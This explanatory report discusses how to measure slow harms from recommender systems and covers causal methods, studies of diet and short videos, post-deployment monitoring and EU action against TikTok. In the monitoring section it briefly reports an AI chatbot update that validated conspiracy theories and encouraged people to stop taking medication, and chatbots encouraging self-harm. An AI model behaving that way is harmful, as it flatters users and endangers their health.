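People shown burger screens gained 1.36 kilograms on average, and people shown mixed ones gained 0.06. The difference of 1.3 kilograms is too large an estimate of the screens' effect, because the recommender steered people who already had the habit towards burgers. Adjusting for the habit means comparing burger screens with mixed ones separately among people with the habit and people without it. Both comparisons give a difference of 0.5 kilograms, which is too small because it leaves out the part of the harm that came from acquiring the habit.

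A *marginal structural model* describes the average outcome that would follow from each sequence of exposures. To fit it, researchers give each person a multiplier equal to 1 divided by the probability of the screen they actually got, given their past. People with the habit had an 80% chance of the burger screen in the second month, so those who got it count 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. People without the habit had a 20% chance, so those who got it count five times. (The first month's screen was a coin toss, so it would multiply everyone equally and can be left out.)

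After this step, 60% of the burger group and 20% of the mixed group have the habit, exactly as if the recommender had ignored habits in the second month. The average gains are 1.1 and 0.2 kilograms, and the difference is the correct 0.9. With the other 760 people included, the fitted model is

average gain = 0.2 + 0.4 × (burgers in month 1) + 0.5 × (burgers in month 2)

The method only works if researchers know everything that influenced both what the recommender showed people and the outcome. Suppose a stressful job made people click on burgers and also gain weight in other ways. If the recommender responded to those clicks, the data would have to include them. A company studying its own recommender can record every input the ranking used and the probability of each recommendation, which outside researchers usually have to guess.

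Every type of user must also have some chance of seeing either screen. If a recommender always shows burgers to burger lovers, no burger lovers see the other screen, so there is no comparison group for them. Randomising a small share of recommendations solves this. For example, the random recommendations that iFood already uses to improve its model could also help to estimate effects on diet.

Long histories are also a problem because the multipliers compound. Someone who had an 80% chance of the burger screen every week, and got it every week for a year, would count as about 110,000 people. Researchers have ways of shrinking such numbers, but with weekly data over several years, a handful of unusual customers can still dominate the result. Grouping the exposure into quarters or years helps, but it ignores changes within each period.

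### What simulated years can add

Simulations can cover decades in an afternoon, but their results are easy to misread. In their 2025 simulation of Amazon shoppers, Barlacchi and colleagues found that recommendations led individuals to buy a wider range of products. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) calls this increase illusory. The new simulation adds data on music listening and varies how often users follow recommendations. Users who follow them more often still end up with more varied consumption than users who follow them less. But when that rate stays fixed, each person's consumption becomes less varied over time with every recommender tested.

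The variety of products people buy can fall over time even if those who often follow recommendations buy a wider variety than those who rarely do. Suppose that shoppers who rarely follow recommendations go from buying 20 kinds of product to 12, while those who often follow them go from 24 to 16. Variety falls by 8 in both groups, but the second group still buys 4 more kinds. The fall over time is not the effect of following recommendations, because it happens in both groups. The comparison between groups, which Barlacchi and colleagues treat as misleading, comes closer to measuring that effect.

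The decline may even come from the assumptions about the simulated users. When they choose for themselves, the program draws 40% of the items they consider from their own past purchases and another 40% from current bestsellers. Users who choose this way will tend to repeat themselves with or without a recommender. Running the simulation without recommendations would show how much of the decline this explains.

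Since the programmer has to assume how people behave, a more dependable use of simulations is to test a study design before anyone pays for it. A researcher could create a million artificial customers whose weight gain persists at 98% a week, and check whether a 12-week trial, a surrogate index or a marginal structural model recovers the effect she built in. A method that fails on artificial customers is unlikely to do better on real ones, and even a method that succeeds may still fail if real customers don't follow the rules she programmed.

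## Reading small, null and conflicting results

Even a method that finds the right answer in simulated data can miss a real effect if the study is too small. In this field, the effects that matter may be around 0.05 standard deviations. If BMI varies as much as it did in the British sample described earlier, that is about a quarter of a BMI unit, or 700 grams for someone 1.6 metres tall. Few people would notice that gain. But if BMI followed a bell curve and 30% of a population had obesity, adding 0.05 standard deviations to everyone's BMI would raise that share to almost 32%.

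### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers randomly assign individuals to two equal groups. The number they need is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Detecting an effect of 0.05 therefore requires about 6,300 people per group.

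Apps often arrive in whole places at once, so researchers compare districts instead. Neighbours share shops, wages and weather, which means that 500 people from one district provide less information than 500 people from all over the country. The *intra-cluster correlation* measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between districts. The economist Pamela Jakiela, in *Clustering*, gives examples from neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, including 0.01 for the assets of small businesses and 0.04 for borrowing from banks. The required sample grows by a factor of

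1 + (people per district − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 500 people per district and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is about 11.

| True effect of 0.05 on | People per group | Districts per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with individuals assigned at random | 6,300 | – |
| Everyone, with whole districts compared | 69,000 | 138 |
| Only the 30% of residents who use the app, with whole districts compared | 770,000 | 1,530 |

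Questioning more people in each district would hardly help, because researchers would need 126 districts per group even with an unlimited number of people in each. Following the same districts over time can reduce the number of districts needed, because it removes lasting differences between them. That number then depends on how strongly changes are correlated among people in the same district, and this correlation may be smaller.

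The last row of the table shows how dilution increases the required sample. If only 30% of residents use the app and nobody else is affected, the average effect in the district is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11. The study would need about 3,000 districts in total, but Indonesia has about 500.

Researchers rarely get to choose how many districts an app enters, so they often take the sample size as given and calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a study of that size would reliably find, usually with 80% power. With 20 districts of 500 people in each group, it is 0.13 standard deviations. A calculation that ignored the clustering of people within districts would wrongly give 0.04. If 30% of residents use the app, the effect on each user would have to be 0.44 standard deviations, or more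 than 2 units of BMI, for the study to detect it reliably.

J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, advises researchers to check in advance what would happen if only half as many people took part as expected. The average effect would be half as large, so they would need four times the sample to detect it. Its lecture *Essentials of Sample Size and Power* (2023) distinguishes "absence of evidence" from "evidence of absence". A study with 20 districts per group that found no significant effect would usually provide only absence of evidence.

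### New supermarkets and American diets

A null result is informative when its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. A good example comes from research on *food deserts*, neighbourhoods without a supermarket. Many American policymakers believed that people there ate badly because they could not easily buy healthy food, and since 2011 a federal programme has awarded nearly $200 million to improve the supply.

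Allcott, Diamond and colleagues tested this belief in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (2019), using the dates and locations of 6,721 supermarket openings between 2004 and 2016. More than 1,000 of these were in former food deserts, according to the researchers' summary in Route Fifty, *Eliminating Food Deserts Won’t Help Poorer Americans Eat Healthier* (2019). They combined these data with grocery records from a panel of about 61,000 households a year for most of the period, and compared each household's purchases before and after a supermarket opened nearby. Supermarkets choose growing neighbourhoods, but they are unlikely to time an opening for the exact quarter in which residents' tastes change.

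The outcome was an index of how healthy a household's groceries were. Households in the top quarter of incomes scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than those in the bottom quarter. After a supermarket opened within a ten-minute drive, the index barely changed. In any quarter of the year, the data ruled out an improvement of more than about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.05 in food deserts. Some of the average effects were statistically significant but too small to matter.

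One nearby supermarket opening raised the diet index by at most 0.02 for low-income households. High-income households had on average 0.44 more supermarkets in their neighbourhoods than low-income households, so local access could explain no more than about 1.5% of the 0.56 gap in the index (0.02 × 0.44 ÷ 0.56).

The researchers also found out why the openings made so little difference. The new store's chain gained about two percentage points of nearby households' grocery spending, but mostly from other supermarkets. Households in areas without a supermarket were already buying 85% of their groceries from supermarkets elsewhere. Americans travel 5.2 miles on average to shop, nearly always by car.

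The result is strong evidence against the claim that poorer Americans eat less healthily because they lack nearby shops. A separate simulation suggests that giving low-income households the same products and prices as high-income ones would close only about 10% of the gap. But these are averages. If the openings helped only one household in ten, such as those without a car, an average improvement of 0.02 would mean an improvement of 0.2 for those households.

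The supermarket result also doesn't rule out an effect of delivery apps on diet. A new supermarket gave most families a second or third way to buy the same vegetables, whereas an app may let someone eat a restaurant meal on an evening when she would otherwise have cooked. The grocery records leave out restaurant food, which supplies about a quarter of the calories Americans eat, and cover too few years to show whether tastes change slowly. Allcott and colleagues also studied households that moved to areas with healthier eating habits, but could follow them for only a few years. They found that the surroundings explained at most 3% of the gap over that time, but they cite other research that found larger long-run associations.

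### Short videos in China

Three studies of short videos in China, such as those on Douyin, have conflicting results on whether watching them harms mental health. Two use the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that interviews the same people every two years. The third uses a national panel covering the same period, probably the same survey.

Liao and Huang (2025), in *Impacts of Algorithm-Powered Short Videos on Employment and Mental Health*, found that watching short videos raised depression scores by 0.096 standard deviations and the probability of having paid work by 7.5 percentage points. In *Flick, Click, and Sick* (2025), Chen, Hou and colleagues found damage to mental health equal to 80% of the effect of unemployment. But a study of 5,053 people who lived in rural areas throughout the survey found that watching almost every day lowered depression scores by about 0.05 standard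 deviations. The benefit appeared in the first survey round after people started watching and had faded by the next.

| | Liao and Huang | Chen and colleagues | Study of rural residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey years | 2012–2022 | 2010–2022 | 2012, 2016, 2020, 2022 |
| Exposure | Watching short videos at all | Exposure to short videos, from data on app use by city | Watching almost every day |
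| Basis of the comparison | People who started watching at different times or never | 4G coverage and mobile internet use before 2016, combined with Douyin's launch | Rural residents who did and did not watch daily |
| Effect on mental health | Harm | Large harm | Brief benefit |
| Rural and urban residents | No significant difference | Rural residents harmed more | No effect in a separate urban sample |

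All three studies report results for rural residents, so the choice of population can't explain the disagreement. The choice between daily and occasional viewing can't explain it either. Liao and Huang found about three times as much harm among daily viewers as among occasional ones, so a study of daily viewers should have found more harm than they did, not a benefit.

The pandemic may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The survey first asked about short videos in 2020, so in the data many people appear to start watching just as Covid arrived. Liao and Huang's main analysis removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, but not local ones. If distress rose more in the cities where people were taking up short videos, the estimated effect of the videos would include some of that rise. Adjusting for each city's infection rate cut the estimate from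 0.096 to 0.077. The study of rural residents instead removes changes that affected a whole province in a given year. This difference in method can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the rural study found no significant effect, rather than harm, when it removed only national changes.

Another problem is that people may start watching short videos at a turning point in their lives. Liao and Huang's estimates imply that short videos raised employment by 27 percentage points among unmarried people and by 4 points among married people. The first figure seems too large to be an effect of the videos. Many of the unmarried viewers were probably leaving school in those years and would have started work anyway. Liao and Huang found no significant difference in earlier trends between people who took up short videos sooner and those who did so later, but that check can miss a sudden change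 when people leave school.

The estimated harm to mental health varies less with age. It is 0.13 standard deviations for people up to 45 and 0.08 for older people, so school-leavers can't account for all of it. Liao and Huang suggest that the harm comes from working more and resting less. Their figures make this doubtful, since viewers with jobs worked only about 40 minutes more a week, and viewers slept about five minutes less a night.

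Chen and colleagues try to avoid the problem of who chooses to watch by using an *instrumental variable*, something that changes people's exposure but affects the outcome in no other way. The estimate is

effect of exposure = effect of the instrument on the outcome ÷ effect of the instrument on exposure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good 4G coverage raises the share of people who watch short videos by 10 percentage points and raises average distress by 0.02 standard deviations. The estimated effect of watching is then 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 standard deviations. But 4G also brings mobile games, online shopping and easy loans. If these caused half of the extra distress, the true effect of the videos would be 0.1 standard deviations. The same amount of distress from these other sources would bias the estimate more if 4G had a smaller effect on viewing, because the estimate would be divided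 by a smaller number.

Liao and Huang used a different instrument, the number of video production companies in other cities, weighted by size and distance. With it, they estimated an effect of 0.66 standard deviations, seven times their main estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 1.28. An instrument also measures the effect only on people whose viewing it changes, and they may be unusually vulnerable. This could explain why instruments give larger estimates, but it doesn't explain the benefit in the countryside.

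The studies probably share most of their respondents, so two findings of harm and one of benefit are not a two-to-one majority. The evidence leans towards harm for the population as a whole, but for rural residents even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In a meta-analysis of short videos and mental health, Tang et al. (2026) call for longitudinal or experimental studies to establish causality. The Chinese studies are already longitudinal, so experiments would probably help more. None of the three can separate the effect of the recommender from that of the videos.

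### Telling a small effect from a small bias

The Chinese estimates from ordinary comparisons lie between −0.1 and +0.1 standard deviations. A slight difference between viewers and non-viewers could create or reverse an effect this small. Several checks can show how much bias a result could withstand.

A *negative control* is an outcome that the system could not have affected but that the suspected bias would affect. Suppose researchers worry that delivery apps launch in towns that are getting richer. They could test whether purchases of new cars also rise after the launches. If they do, rising incomes may explain the weight gain too. The shampoo in the study of the soft drinks levy served a similar purpose. A good negative control is hard to find for an app that does many things. In Indonesia, spending on things other than food rose after the super apps arrived. This would normally be a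 clear warning of bias, but the apps also created jobs, which could have raised that spending.

Placebo dates test for an effect before the real change, so they can miss a divergence that begins at the same time as the change but has another cause. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives the example of boys' and girls' heights, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Someone who relied on the earlier trends might conclude that bar mitzvahs, which take place at 13, make boys taller.

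Placebo tests also tend to have low power. Suppose an app has no effect on obesity, which was already rising slightly faster in the towns that got it. If the trend is small enough that a placebo test detects it only half the time, the main analysis will also show a significant effect about half the time, assuming similar periods and precision, rather than the 5% of the time that readers expect. In simulations based on papers from three leading economics journals, trends this hard to detect often produced biases as large as the estimated effects. One remedy is to pass a study only if its data rule out a large difference in earlier trends.

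Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, go further and calculate what would follow if the trends were not parallel. Their main approach assumes that

largest departure per period after the change ≤ M × largest departure per period before it

The researcher varies M. Suppose that, before an app arrived, the gap in obesity between towns with and without it never changed by more than 0.1 percentage points in a year. Three years after the launch, the gap is 0.9 points wider. If M is 1, the gap could have changed by up to 0.3 points without the app, so the app's effect is between 0.6 and 1.2 points. If M is 2, the range is 0.3 to 1.5 points. If M is 3, the range reaches zero, so 3 is the *breakdown value*, the size of departure needed to overturn the conclusion.

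The example ignores sampling error, but the actual method includes it, which widens the range. A health study, *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), reports confidence intervals for M at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so readers can choose the assumption they find believable. One odd year can determine the largest earlier departure, so *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) also allows researchers to use the average departure.

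This method makes slow harms harder to establish, because the departures it permits add up over time. If the app's effect levelled off at 0.9 points and researchers measured it after six years instead of three, the breakdown value would fall from 3 to 1.5. The method also assumes that past differences in trends indicate how badly trends could diverge later. For short videos in China, nothing in the earlier surveys resembled the pandemic, so even a breakdown value of 2 would not be very reassuring.

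For comparisons between users and non-users, epidemiologists often report an *E-value*. It is the minimum strength that an unmeasured confounder would need, in its relation to both the exposure and the outcome, to explain away the whole result. If RR is the ratio of the risk among exposed people to the risk among unexposed people, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An earlier section reported that users of delivery apps were 84% more likely to be living with obesity. Treating this as a risk ratio of 1.84 gives an E-value of about 3.1, meaning that a confounder such as night work would have to be linked to at least a threefold difference in both app use and obesity to explain the whole association. For the lower end of the confidence interval, a ratio of 1.2, about a 1.7-fold difference in both would be enough.

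In the invented example of an app that raises obesity from 30% to 31%, the risk ratio is 1.03 and the E-value is only 1.2. A confounder that made people about 20% more likely to use the app and 20% more likely to have obesity could produce the entire difference. Simply comparing users with non-users can therefore hardly ever establish a harm this small, however large the sample.

When researchers measure many outcomes, as they did in the Douyin experiment, they are more likely to find a significant effect by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With 20 outcomes, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, which nearly doubles the sample needed to detect any one effect with the same power. Researchers can avoid much of that increase by naming one main outcome in advance or combining related outcomes into an index, as the study of early Facebook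 did.

Such corrections do not reduce bias. Liao and Huang found that seven of the eight symptoms in the depression score got significantly worse. That makes a chance result unlikely, but if people started watching videos because they were lonely, loneliness could have worsened all eight symptoms.

### People who gain and people who lose

An accurate average can hide harm if a system hurts some people and helps others. In the first half of 2023, 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 reported every evening for 100 days on their mood and the time they had spent on their favourite social media platforms. In *From days to months*, Siebers and colleagues (2025) found that the average standardised association between daily use and stress was 0.03, which they call negligible. But heavier use went with more stress for 37% of the adolescents, less stress for 14%, and no difference in stress for the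 other 49%.

van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, analysed the same diaries for happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The averages were again small, between −0.06 and −0.09, but consistently negative. Heavier use went with lower happiness for 64% of the adolescents and with greater happiness for 11%.

The results also differed by platform. More time on TikTok was associated with less closeness to friends (−0.09), and more time on WhatsApp with more closeness (+0.17). These associations would partly cancel out in a study that measured only total time on social media. The pattern is consistent with recommended videos doing more harm than messages from friends, but it doesn't establish this. The adolescents reported their use and their feelings on the same evening, and Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social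 Media and Teen Mental Health* that the direction of cause is open. A teenager may watch TikTok because she has had a lonely day, or message her friends because they have just been out together.

Chance can also inflate the percentages of people counted as harmed or helped. With about 92 diaries per person, an association calculated separately for each person would typically be off by about 0.1 through chance. Suppose the true association with stress were 0.03 for everybody. Chance would then put the estimates for about 42% of the adolescents above 0.05, van der Wal and colleagues' cutoff for harm, and 22% below −0.05. Their statistical model reduces this problem by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average, so some of the reported variation is probably real.

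These person-specific associations may not last, though. *Changing or stable?* measured them twice, six months apart, in 297 younger Dutch adolescents, and the two measurements correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25, depending on the outcome. Either the effects of social media on a given teenager change a great deal within half a year, or the individual estimates are mostly noise. In both cases, a teenager who appears to be harmed in one study could easily appear unaffected in the next. Johannes et al. (2024) recommend that researchers either look for systematic factors that explain the variation or commit fully to studying single individuals.

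Siebers and colleagues also found that the association with stress grew from 0.03 for days to 0.05 for weeks and 0.13 for months. At the monthly level, heavier use was associated with more stress for 73% of the adolescents. This pattern is consistent with accumulating stress, but averaging over a month removes some of the random variation in daily answers, which can strengthen an association even if stress does not accumulate. The study lasted 100 days, so each person's monthly estimate rests on only about three months. An exam season could raise both stress and phone use for weeks.

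Gender, age and resilience did not explain who became more stressed. But a different study, *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, found that the association between social media use and later wellbeing was more negative among people who were depressed, lonely or dissatisfied with their lives.

A trial can be much smaller if researchers know which users to study. Suppose a new ranking worsens the mood of a quarter of users by 0.2 standard deviations, improves that of another quarter by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. The average effect is zero, so comparing averages would not reveal the harm, however many people took part. The ranking would widen the spread of moods by about 1%, but detecting that would take about 79,000 people per group. If researchers correctly suspected in advance that lonely users were the ones at risk, about 400 lonely users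 per group would be enough.

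## Running the measurements as routine monitoring

Studies of social media often describe platforms that have since changed. Bernard points out that at least two and a half years passed between the Dutch diary study's data collection and its final publication. In that time, a company that retrains its ranking model every day, as Wolt does, would have trained about 900 new models. Medicine has a similar problem because some side effects appear only once a product is in use, so regulators keep monitoring products after approval instead of relying on one-off studies.

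### How vaccine monitoring works

Drug and vaccine monitoring has three stages: a *signal* (a first hint of harm), *confirmation* that the product caused it, and *action*. The American rotavirus vaccine RotaShield went through all three in about a year. Doctors began giving it to infants in late 1998. By July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone, had received 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded into itself, a dangerous and normally rare condition. Health officials recommended a pause. Researchers then compared infants with and without the condition and confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk by roughly one case per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.

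Action can also be milder. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration may add only a warning label.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reporting systems for AI. Users would report bad experiences, an administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action. Something like this has already happened informally. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the update about a week later. But those users could see the problem in a single conversation, whereas a slow gain in weight only becomes visible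 over time.

Monitoring also means testing the same data repeatedly, which produces false alarms. Suppose a delivery company compares two equally harmless rankings every quarter for two and a half years, and raises the alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Over the ten looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, if each quarter adds the same amount of new data. (It would be 40% if the tests were independent, but each look reuses all the earlier data.)

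*Sequential testing* brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5% by setting a stricter threshold. With ten planned looks at the data, the company can require a difference of about 2.56 standard errors at every look, instead of the usual 1.96, or it can start at about 6.6 and lower the threshold to about 2.1 by the last look. The constant threshold detects large, immediate harms sooner, but the falling one is better suited to harms that take years to appear because it loses almost no sensitivity at the end.

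The comparison with vaccines has limits. Infants given RotaShield all received the same vaccine, each on a recorded date, while a recommender has no fixed dose and may change every week. By the time researchers confirm that a ranking made people gain weight, the company will have replaced it. Researchers can still test a lasting policy, such as "rank by predicted orders and retrain daily", against an unchanging alternative, such as sorting by distance.

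Reports are also much less useful for slow harms. Most of the extra bowel cases occurred within two weeks of vaccination, and the condition is otherwise so rare in infants that 15 reports stood out. Weight gain is common and gradual, so a rise in reports might only reflect newspaper coverage of the app. But a company can assign rankings to millions of people at random and restore an old one within hours, so recommender monitoring can rely much more on experiments than vaccine monitoring does.

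### Why incident counts miss slow harm

Most public monitoring of AI still relies on incident reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines two of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database (1,460 incidents) and an OECD monitor (9,218 incidents). Both draw mainly on news articles.

An incident has to pass six filters to get into such a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI caused it, and a record must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if 80% of the incidents of some kind pass each filter, 26% end up in the database. If only 20% pass each one, about 1 in 16,000 does. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that slow, diffuse harms are among the least likely to appear.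 Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern.

Existing incident counts are hard to interpret. They can rise because people report more incidents, because more people use the system, or because the system does more harm per use. Reports also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The paper tried to correct for delays, media attention and miles driven, and concluded that statistical models could inform a panel of experts but not replace it.

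Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a precise *monitoring question* with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For a delivery app, the question might be "Among adults who opened their first account in January (subject) and see the personalised ranking (opportunity), how many develop obesity (risk event) within two years (timeframe)?"

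Mengesha and colleagues based SORT partly on PICO, a format from medicine that stands for patient, intervention, comparison and outcome, but SORT has no comparison. This matters little for a chatbot that encourages suicide. It matters more for obesity, because most people who develop obesity while using an app would have developed it anyway. For such harms, the question should be how many more people develop obesity with the ranking than in a similar group without it. Mengesha and colleagues do say that a full analysis must consider net harm.

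The analyst next estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by estimates that combine partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Dividing harm by exposure shows whether the system has become more dangerous or is only being used more. Total harm and harm per unit of exposure can each rise or fall, which gives four possible trajectories.

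| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | *Escalating*: investigate urgently, perhaps regulate | *Concentrating*: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | *Mitigating*: safeguards may be working, so keep watching | *Receding*: further action may be unnecessary |

If the data can't establish one of the trends, the question is *unclassifiable*.

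Their main example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations that were harmful therefore fell from 60% to 33%, so they classify the trajectory as "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose. Allowing for uncertainty, they give this classification a probability of 59%. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

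Mengesha and colleagues made these estimates by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate in OpenAI's own tests, assuming that other chatbots failed equally often. The fall in harm per conversation therefore reflects only OpenAI's improving test results. The tests also used "challenging" conversations, so the estimate of millions of harmful responses is probably too high. The downward trend is more reliable, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out.

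The method can give the wrong trajectory for slow harms. Suppose an app had 1 million users in the year before the table starts, and each year it causes obesity in 1% of the previous year's users.

| Year | Users | New cases | Cases per user | Trajectory since previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1.0% | – |
| 2 | 3 million | 10,000 | 0.3% | Mitigating |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 30,000 | 0.9% | Escalating |

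Suppose an app harms 1% of its users every year, and the harm takes a year to appear. Dividing each year's cases by the previous year's users would give 1% every time, but analysts can do this only if they know how long the harm takes to appear.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports to capture, and that measuring these requires surveys and data from the companies.

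### A plan for one delivery app

Suppose a food delivery company has 5 million customers in one country and sorts restaurants by distance. It wants to introduce a personalised ranking and open in 40 new towns. An outside research institute could monitor the effects as follows.

1. **Baseline.** For a year before the change, the company records the energy and salt in every order and archives menus and home screens.
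2. **Panel.** The institute recruits 10,000 customers who agree to weigh themselves and answer questions about their diet every six months, and to let it link the answers to their orders. It recruits them before assigning rankings, so the ranking can't affect who joins, and it keeps following people who delete the app.
3. **Holdout.** The institute randomly selects 50,000 customers, including half the panel, to keep the distance ranking for 30 months. They receive all other updates. Sorting by distance needs no training data, so this version does not go stale.
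4. **Staggered launch.** The company opens in five new towns each quarter, in random order. The institute surveys residents of all 40 towns, including those who never order, and checks whether restaurants change their menus. This captures spillovers that the holdout misses, although 40 towns are too few to detect a small effect on weight.
5. **Log.** The company records the date, purpose and reach of every ranking change, and stores the model version behind every screen. It randomises 0.5% of recommendations and records their probabilities.
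6. **Triggers.** Before launch, the company and the institute publish the results that would require a response. An independent board decides whether they have occurred.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| At any of ten quarterly looks, the average order exceeds the holdout's by more than 2.56 standard errors (about 5 kilocalories) | Investigate: check the data, find likely causes in the log and test them on a new random sample |
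| The new test confirms the effect, and the difference is at least 40 kilocalories | Change the ranking within a month and test again |
| At 24 months, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on BMI is entirely above zero | Withdraw the ranking and return everyone to sorting by distance |
| At 24 months, the interval includes both zero and 0.2 BMI units | Continue for another year |
| At 24 months, the interval includes zero but lies entirely below 0.2 units | Keep the ranking and draw a new holdout |

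The thresholds come from a judgement about how much harm matters. For someone 1.6 metres tall, 0.2 BMI units is about half a kilogram. By a common rule of thumb, eating 24 extra kilocalories a day eventually makes an adult 1 kilogram heavier, so half a kilogram corresponds to 12 a day. For a customer who orders once a week and eats the same as before at other meals, that is 84 extra kilocalories per order. The company would have to change the ranking when the increase reached about half that, long before the weight data could show whether customers were gaining weight.

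Adjusting for weight at the start greatly reduces the number of people the panel needs. If starting weight explains 80% of the variation in weight two years later, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 1,250 people per group instead of 6,300. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 people in each half of the panel stay for two years. The confidence interval would then extend about 0.12 BMI units either side of the estimate. A harmless ranking would have a 90% chance of passing and a 2.5% chance of being wrongly withdrawn. A ranking that added 0.2 BMI units would have a 90% chance of being withdrawn.

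These figures assume that people leave both halves of the panel for similar reasons. If customers who gain weight on the personalised ranking are more likely to stop weighing themselves, the ranking will look safer than it is. The plan should also name a vulnerable group in advance, such as people who already ordered several times a week during the baseline year.

### The case for government monitoring

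A company has little reason to adopt such a plan voluntarily, because it costs money and may produce evidence against the company's own product. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take the lead on monitoring AI, because companies have weak incentives to share what they know and outside researchers have limited access. Governments can require reports, fund independent analysis and act on the findings. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) cites social media as a warning. Because platforms did not have to monitor or report harms systematically, policymakers learned of the risks only after they had become crises.

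Stein and colleagues want governments to link information on where companies have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what happens to those people. They suggest asking for basic figures, such as the number of users and the amount of use in each region, which researchers could compare with regional outcomes. Their paper is mainly about language models, but usage figures for delivery apps would be just as useful.

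There are precedents, such as Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. But Stein and colleagues claim only that monitoring in other industries has been "at least partly effective". For example, accident investigations sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

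### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess systemic risks, including risks to public health, minors, and physical and mental wellbeing, and consider how their recommenders contribute to them. They must take effective measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data to study these risks. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

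The European Commission is testing these duties on TikTok. It opened proceedings in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a briefing by the law firm Schjødt. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law and suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

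The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok, dated 6 November 2026, deals directly with cumulative harm. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed responds to a user's interest in a topic by showing more of it, which can damage mental health if the topic is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding. If the Commission upholds it, the fine could reach 6% of global annual revenue.

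The Commission's case is that TikTok assessed the risk inadequately and did too little to reduce it, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made anyone depressed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains what was missing from TikTok's 2025 assessment. The company's main safeguard is software that avoids showing many similar videos in a row on themes that its rules allow but that could become harmful through repetition. Yet its evidence that the remaining risk was only "Medium" included the number of videos it had removed for breaking the rules. That number doesn't measure whether users still see repeated permitted videos on the same theme. A better measure would be how often, and for how long, users receive such sequences, which TikTok could calculate from its logs.

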